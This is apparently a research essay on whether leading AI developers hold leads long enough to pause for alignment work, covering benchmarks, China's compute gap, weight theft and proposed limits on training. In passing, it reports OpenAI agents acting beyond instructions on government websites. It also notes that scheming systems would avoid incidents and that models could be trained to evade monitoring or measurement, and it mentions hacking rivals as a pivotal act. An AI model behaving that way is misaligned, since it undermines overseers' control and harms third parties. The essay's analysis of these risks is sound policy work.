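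The leader can also change depending on the skill tested. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics, but three points behind it in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different test but also finds it weak at software engineering. A company needs a lead in the skills its plan depends on, such as research skills for automated alignment research or hacking for disabling rivals' training runs. Even a high overall score may not mean a model can do the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on real tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

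### Models that nobody outside has used

For either plan, the relevant lead is the gap between the companies' best internal systems. It equals the gap between their public models, plus the time the leader holds back its models, minus the time the rival holds back its own. If two companies' public models are level, but one company's internal model is three months ahead of its public model and the other's is only one month ahead, the first company has a two-month lead that doesn't appear in public benchmark results.

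On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one internal model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

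At 14 points a year, a 6.9-point lead equals about six months. One commenter thinks Anthropic now gains about two points a month, which would make the lead three and a half months. The same commenter puts the usual delay between Anthropic's internal and public models at two to three months. These figures are rough because they mix two indexes with slightly different scales, but they suggest that the part of a lead hidden in unreleased models can be as large as the visible part.

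OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, so Anthropic's head start over its own public model is not a lead over OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's *pretraining loss* two weeks before Anthropic published its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from huge amounts of writing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that companies rarely share this number, and that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two companies with the same loss could therefore be months apart in what their systems can do. The comparison also works only if both companies measure the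 loss on the same text.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other figures that companies could publish: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders judge how fast one company is moving, but they could work out its lead only if its rivals published the figures too.

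### What people in the race think

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the estimate from Amodei's November essay that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Amodei knows what Anthropic has in its data centres and hears a good deal about its competitors.

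"Rarely more than" sets an upper limit, so Amodei could believe that today's leads are much shorter. The essay uses the estimate to show that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, and a small lead supports that claim better than a large one. The estimate is still probably the best single one available, because few people outside Anthropic have seen as much.

CA23's figure of less than a month is for the lead Anthropic would have on the day it wanted to pause. A company can be a few months ahead for part of a year and still have almost no lead on that day, since the order changes with each round of models. If CA23 is right, even the six-week delay that Amodei announced is longer than Anthropic's lead would be.

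The size of the lead depends heavily on which rival it is measured against. If only Anthropic stops, the relevant rival is OpenAI or Google, but if all the leading US companies join a pause of the kind Alexander proposes, it is probably a Chinese developer.

### The gap to open-weight and Chinese models

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run the model. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Open-weight models show fairly directly how close the followers are, because a developer that publishes its best model isn't hiding much.

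Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares each open-weight model's release date with that of the first public closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November with about the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model released, the gap had grown to 93 days. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models started about two to six months behind. For example, Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 started 130 days behind.

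The measured lag falls whenever a follower releases a model and then grows until the follower's next release. It was two months on 4 November and three a month later. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic's private models are two to three months ahead of its public ones, Moonshot was five or six months behind on 3 December, minus any lead that Moonshot's own private models had over its public ones. This fits Amodei's estimate.

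Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla fits trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though a difference between two fitted growth rates is weak evidence for a forecast. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds this larger gap on tests that cover only hacking and computer defence. A larger gap in these skills would help a leader whose pivotal act relied on breaking into computers.

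Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare all past models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the era in which it was made. Once an old benchmark becomes too easy, a leader and a follower can both score nearly full marks, which hides the gap between them.

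### How much the chips matter

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on four buildings in satellite pictures to estimate how much power the computers inside could use, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably there. The three buildings already running have the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's total output of computing power to be about 4% of Nvidia's.

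Despite the 14-fold gap in chips, one Chinese site, Horinger, could train a model like most of the Claude models released in 2026 if its engineers knew how. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of those models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips at Horinger run at half their capacity, they can complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month, or between two weeks and two months across the range that Cottier and Bye give.

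But a company also uses chips for failed experiments, for customers and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. A developer with 14 times as many chips can run about 14 times as many copies of the same system. Computing power may therefore be a poor guide to who is ahead today but a much better guide to who will pull ahead once AI does most of the research.

A count of the chips inside China also misses those that Chinese companies use abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s. That is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site and nearly as much as that of Colossus 2. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million. Smugglers have also supplied chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data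 suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, names smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models as the three things that kept Chinese companies close. The United States is now trying to close these routes. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 on a rule that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. American AI companies are also making their models harder to copy. Parekh expects the US lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end of its estimate.

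The nine-month figure is a forecast made within days of the new rule. Chinese companies keep the models and knowledge they already have, so a chip shortage will mainly affect the models they train next. If the rule works, it will widen the gap between countries, but it won't extend the lead of an American company whose nearest rival is also American.

For each of these leads, the table uses the earlier assumptions about automated alignment research: 24 months of human work, a 15-fold speed-up and one month in reserve after the handoff.

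| Lead | Length | Share of research that can stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's when it wants to stop, according to CA23 | Under 1 month | Does not fit |
| One US company over another, taking Amodei's "few months" as three | 3 months | 2% |
| Best public closed model over Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka | 93 days | 2% |
| United States over China under the new rules, according to Ahmed and Parekh | Up to 9 months | Up to 29% |
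| United States over China, Amodei's upper limit | 6–12 months | 15–42% |

No single US company seems to have a lead long enough for even one long training run, though a joint lead over China might be. On the same assumptions, a pivotal act that first needed three more months of capability work would take at least 5.6 months, so the leads in the first three rows would be too short for that as well.

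### How a lead can disappear

Even a nine-month lead can end on the day someone steals the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief still needs chips to run the model, so a country with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a fourteenth as many copies. The leader would therefore keep part of its research advantage, but even one copy could do harm if the people running it were careless.

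According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic delayed training its next model mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Whether such a delay increases a company's expected lead depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company six months ahead has a 50% chance of losing its whole lead to theft, so its expected lead is three months. If six weeks of security work cuts that chance to 20%, the company has an 80% chance of keeping a lead of four and a half months, so its expected lead rises to 3.6 months. For a company only three months ahead, the same work would reduce the expected lead from 1.5 months to 1.2, so the company would need other benefits of better security to justify the delay.

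Ideas are harder to keep secret than weights because staff carry them in their heads. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs in a safety report could accelerate a rival, a good part of Anthropic's lead consists of knowledge that can be written down. A rival that learned it would still need weeks or months to catch up, because it would have to train a new model, whereas a thief with the weights would need almost no time.

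Rivals can also copy a model without stealing its weights. In *distillation*, a developer asks someone else's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the follower skips much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. One commenter on the six-week delay thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, and that these companies are starting to fall behind as a result. The commenter expects this to make stealing the weights more attractive.

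## Whether a leading developer would slow down to use its lead

A lead that survives theft and copying helps automated alignment research only if the developer slows down and uses up the lead. The developer then loses sales and rank long before anyone can tell whether the research succeeded. A developer preparing a pivotal act has the same losses while it aligns its system for the task.

### How much care a race allows

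*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the choice between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of capability, then chooses how much care to take, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

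The teams also differ from real companies because a single number, which the paper calls *enmity*, measures how much they dislike losing. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore thinks a rival's safe victory is no better than a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader takes care of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own care to just under 0.2. That gives the second team a score of almost 0.2, because its AI will probably cause a disaster. With an enmity of 1, letting the leader win would give it nothing, so it overtakes. With an enmity of 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.25, so it holds back. The most care the leader can take without being overtaken is:

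> leader's care = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

In this example, that is 0.3 with full enmity and 0.6 with half.

The leader in this model therefore does use up its lead. It gains nothing from winning by a wide margin and wants to avoid a disaster, so it gives up all its spare capability to be more careful. The danger comes from the lead being too short.

The next table gives the chance of disaster in the model if each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

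| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Half enmity, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, everyone knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |
| Full enmity, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. Knowing each other's positions also makes it more dangerous, which the paper describes as surprising. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a level of care suited to an average race, but a leader who sees a rival just behind can take almost no care without losing its lead. When capability matters more, the gaps between teams are larger and the danger is lower. With two teams, full enmity and known positions, the risk falls from 67% to 23% when capability ranges from 0 to 4 instead of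 0 to 1.

In the model, publishing measurements of companies' progress without also agreeing on a limit would make a close race worse, which complicates the case for publication. But publication might also be the only way to check whether companies are keeping to a limit, and the model doesn't include limits.

The model's leader is also more willing to slow down than a real one is likely to be. A real company earns more by selling a better AI system, even if it would have stayed ahead with a worse one. It also has to compete again after each release, so if it gives up its lead now, it may not have one when it needs it most. And all the teams in the model agree on how dangerous a careless AI is, while a real chief executive who thinks the risk is small has much less reason to slow down.

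### Promises and emergency stops

OpenAI's 2023 promise to give its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured was an early test of whether a leading developer would divert resources to safety. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never came close to getting that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned the same month and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI could have kept the promise and continued its capabilities work with the other four-fifths of those chips and everything it bought later. The short-lead plan would require much more, because a company would have to put most of its resources into safety for months.

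Companies have also written exceptions for competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its share of the extra risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

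Each exception makes sense for a single company, since staying careful does little good if a rival is about to cause the same harm. But if every company has such an exception, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them.

*Time* reported in February 2026 that a new version of Anthropic's policy promised to delay development only if the company's leaders thought Anthropic led the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to a promise to use up any lead it has, but the condition may not hold when it matters. In mid-November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were roughly level, and in a tie like that, both companies can truthfully say they aren't ahead.

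Leading developers have paused training when something went wrong. In late September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found freely available information connected with the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. It was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

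KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October OpenAI said it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training. The halt therefore lasted about four weeks at most. Less than four weeks after that announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Anthropic's best public model, so the halt did not visibly harm OpenAI's position, though the company may have done most of the work on that model before the halt.

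This shows that a leading company can stop for weeks without collapsing. But an emergency stop is easier to justify to staff and investors than the pause in the short-lead plan, which might have to begin when nothing seems wrong. A scheming system would try not to cause an incident, so a company that stops only after an incident may never stop because of scheming, the most dangerous kind of failure.

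### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei has asked for a slower race in two essays. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared in September 2026 and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Amodei writes that it has begun working with such evaluators.

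The second essay, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. No incident prompted this. The delay applies to pretraining, not to all of the company's research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Anthropic also moved technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, more than 100 of them according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

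Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will try waiting 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The rule doesn't seem to stop Anthropic from using the model for alignment research during those two weeks, which would give safety research a short head start with each new model.

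Anthropic announced the delay under new commercial pressure. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A company that wanted only to please new shareholders would probably not have announced a delay eleven days later. Still, six weeks is shorter than the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C, and Anthropic hasn't stopped its capability work.

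### Why six weeks becomes three days

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much each step would slow AI progress. They measured most of the delays by how much later AI would reach two of their milestones, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the more capable TED-AI.

| Step | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
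| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | SAR arrives about 2 weeks later, TED-AI about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | SAR arrives about 2 months later, TED-AI about 3.5–5 months later |

All the estimates are very uncertain, and the last row is based on the generous assumption that companies apply the wait to every small improvement in a model. Lifland also thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low.

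Delaying one part of AI development delays the whole by much less, because the other parts continue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new model makes a company's research 20% faster than the last one did. During a 14-day wait for a new model, researchers using the old one do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose only 2.3 days. If six models in a row are delayed this way, the company loses two weeks in total. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it loses 10 to 15 days per model, or two to three months over all six. Lifland's far more detailed model gives similar results for the first milestone. The second milestone comes later, after more models have been delayed.

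By the same arithmetic, going without the next model for six weeks would cause a one-time delay of seven days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the chips reserved for pretraining can run other experiments in the meantime and researchers can keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning. When the postponed run starts in January, it can also use any better methods they found in December.

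This affects how much Anthropic loses by delaying, as well as how much time the delay gives everyone else. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial". But if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, Anthropic has given up about three days, rather than six weeks, of the lead that matters for either plan. It may lose more than three days' worth of sales if its next product is late.

The modelling leaves out some of the delay's intended benefits. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if capabilities hardly slow down. But the company can't count those weeks as time in which its AI stayed near human level unless it also slows the research.

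### Limits that apply to rivals as well

A company would lose much less by slowing down if its rivals had to slow down too. To arrange this, Pachocki proposed in November that companies agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that none of them cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone he suggested was a replacement for monitoring what models write when they reason. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him predicting more transformative abilities when *log-perplexity*, a form of pretraining loss, falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. He doesn't know what these abilities will be, and thinks companies may not be testing for them yet.

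The limit would have to mean the same thing for every company. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, the second has a loss per token about 19% lower, so a naive limit would stop it first. This seems fixable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of text for testing every company's models.

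Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and said that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but listed three drawbacks of basing the limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores he used to illustrate the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

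Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might not agree on whether a subtler change was cheating or a real improvement in method.

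His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit meant to give alignment research more time could then push companies towards the kind of training most likely to go wrong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a related point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

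Such unused progress is called an *overhang*, and it affects how long a limit can last. If algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a company that broke a limit after one year could immediately get 3.5 times as much out of its chips. A thief who copied the unused methods would get the same jump. Larsen and colleagues also think current pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a SAR, which could then build something smarter despite the cap.

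They still support Pachocki's proposal because an imperfect limit would slow progress for a while, and companies could improve it once they had agreed to one. Kaplan wants to add other measurements: a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would catch a model like o3, but they are harder to define than loss, and a company might train its models to do worse on them.

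### Capping the chips used for research

Larsen prefers to cap the share of computing power that companies use for capability research, as proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). In one example, a company uses 66% of its chips for capability research without a cap. With a cap, it uses 20% for capability research and 51% to serve customers. This kind of slowdown would cost less than a shutdown because the company can keep its chips running and earn money from many of them.

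Each company would keep a record of every job its chips run, including who started it and what code and data it used. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects it said were not capability work. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen don't think these basic checks would be enough if companies were determined to cheat, for instance by using chips left out of the records. They think stronger auditing could bring the error as low as about 6%.

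Deciding what counts as capabilities work is hard because much research helps with both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They want to exempt narrow safety research, so that a company can use the rest of its chips for it. They also want to exempt access by outside users, because it spreads power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would count the work as capabilities, because wrongly allowing it is worse than wrongly limiting it.

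A cap like this suits automated alignment research better than a limit on loss does. It slows the work that leads to a dangerous successor and leaves chips free to run automated safety researchers. If rivals accept the same cap, the leader can slow that work without using up its lead. A company planning a pivotal act might have more trouble, because it would need capability work if its system wasn't strong enough yet, and auditors would be reading its records while it prepared.

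The cap would create an overhang too. Companies could move their chips back to capability research in a day, and the longer the cap had lasted, the more chips they could move.

### Putting the limits into law

A voluntary limit lasts only as long as every important company wants it to. Amodei's second essay therefore proposes legislation with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training or using a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Governments could also stop companies from training or using models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

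Lifland supports the evaluators, the testing and the waiting period, though he wants a longer wait. He disagrees about the thresholds and would rather cap computing power. A threshold requires somebody to decide whether a company's safety measures are good enough, and he doesn't think the science of risk assessment can settle disputes about this yet. He would still let governments block a model, since otherwise the companies would be judging the risks of their own work.

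A national law would not bind Chinese developers. In Lifland's modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days postpones TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. That would use up most of a six-month lead over China, or less than half of a twelve-month lead, if Chinese companies didn't slow down as well. They probably would slow down somewhat, because many of them learn from American models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

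The details of a law can also undo its purpose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than no bill. In the November essay, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

Political support for slowing down is unsettled. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and would stay there. OpenAI now supports some kind of limit. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. With the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic asking for rules, it is harder to argue that slowing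 down is simply bad for business. They still might not agree on a rule that hurt one company more than the other.

### Whether a careful leader improves its rivals

If no agreement or law is in place in time, Amodei relies on what he calls the "Race to the Top". In this strategy, Anthropic builds AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, and competitors copy them because staff and customers prefer careful companies. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but well enough, and says it has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

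Mowshowitz thinks the race on safety can't be separated from the race to superintelligence. Anthropic's competitors copy its pace as well as its safety practices, so they become somewhat more careful but also move faster towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind, so Anthropic could keep part of the benefit without leading. Mowshowitz also doubts part of the evidence, because job candidates might praise a safety practice to improve their chances of being hired at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

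He does credit Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when it hurts the company. CA23 does too, and thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), questions how leaders of AI companies justify racing. They admit that superintelligence might destroy humanity, but say that they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than others would. Soares isn't sure whether this can justify building superintelligence, but he is sure that anyone who builds it has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the situation that forces the choice. The day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement with a similar complaint. According to the statement, as quoted in the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), Anthropic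 warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

Both criticisms came before the second essay, and its delay and call for legislation partly address them. Mowshowitz had read that essay when he called Anthropic's standards inadequate.

Whether a leading developer would slow down depends largely on which safety practices its competitors would copy. *Racing to the Precipice* treats caution as always a competitive disadvantage, so in its model nobody would copy it. Amodei's stories about recruits suggest that some cautious practices attract enough good staff to outweigh their disadvantages, which gives competitors a strong reason to copy them. Giving outside evaluators access may be one such practice. A six-month halt to capability research is a much greater disadvantage, and a rival that responds by speeding up could take customers and some of the staff.
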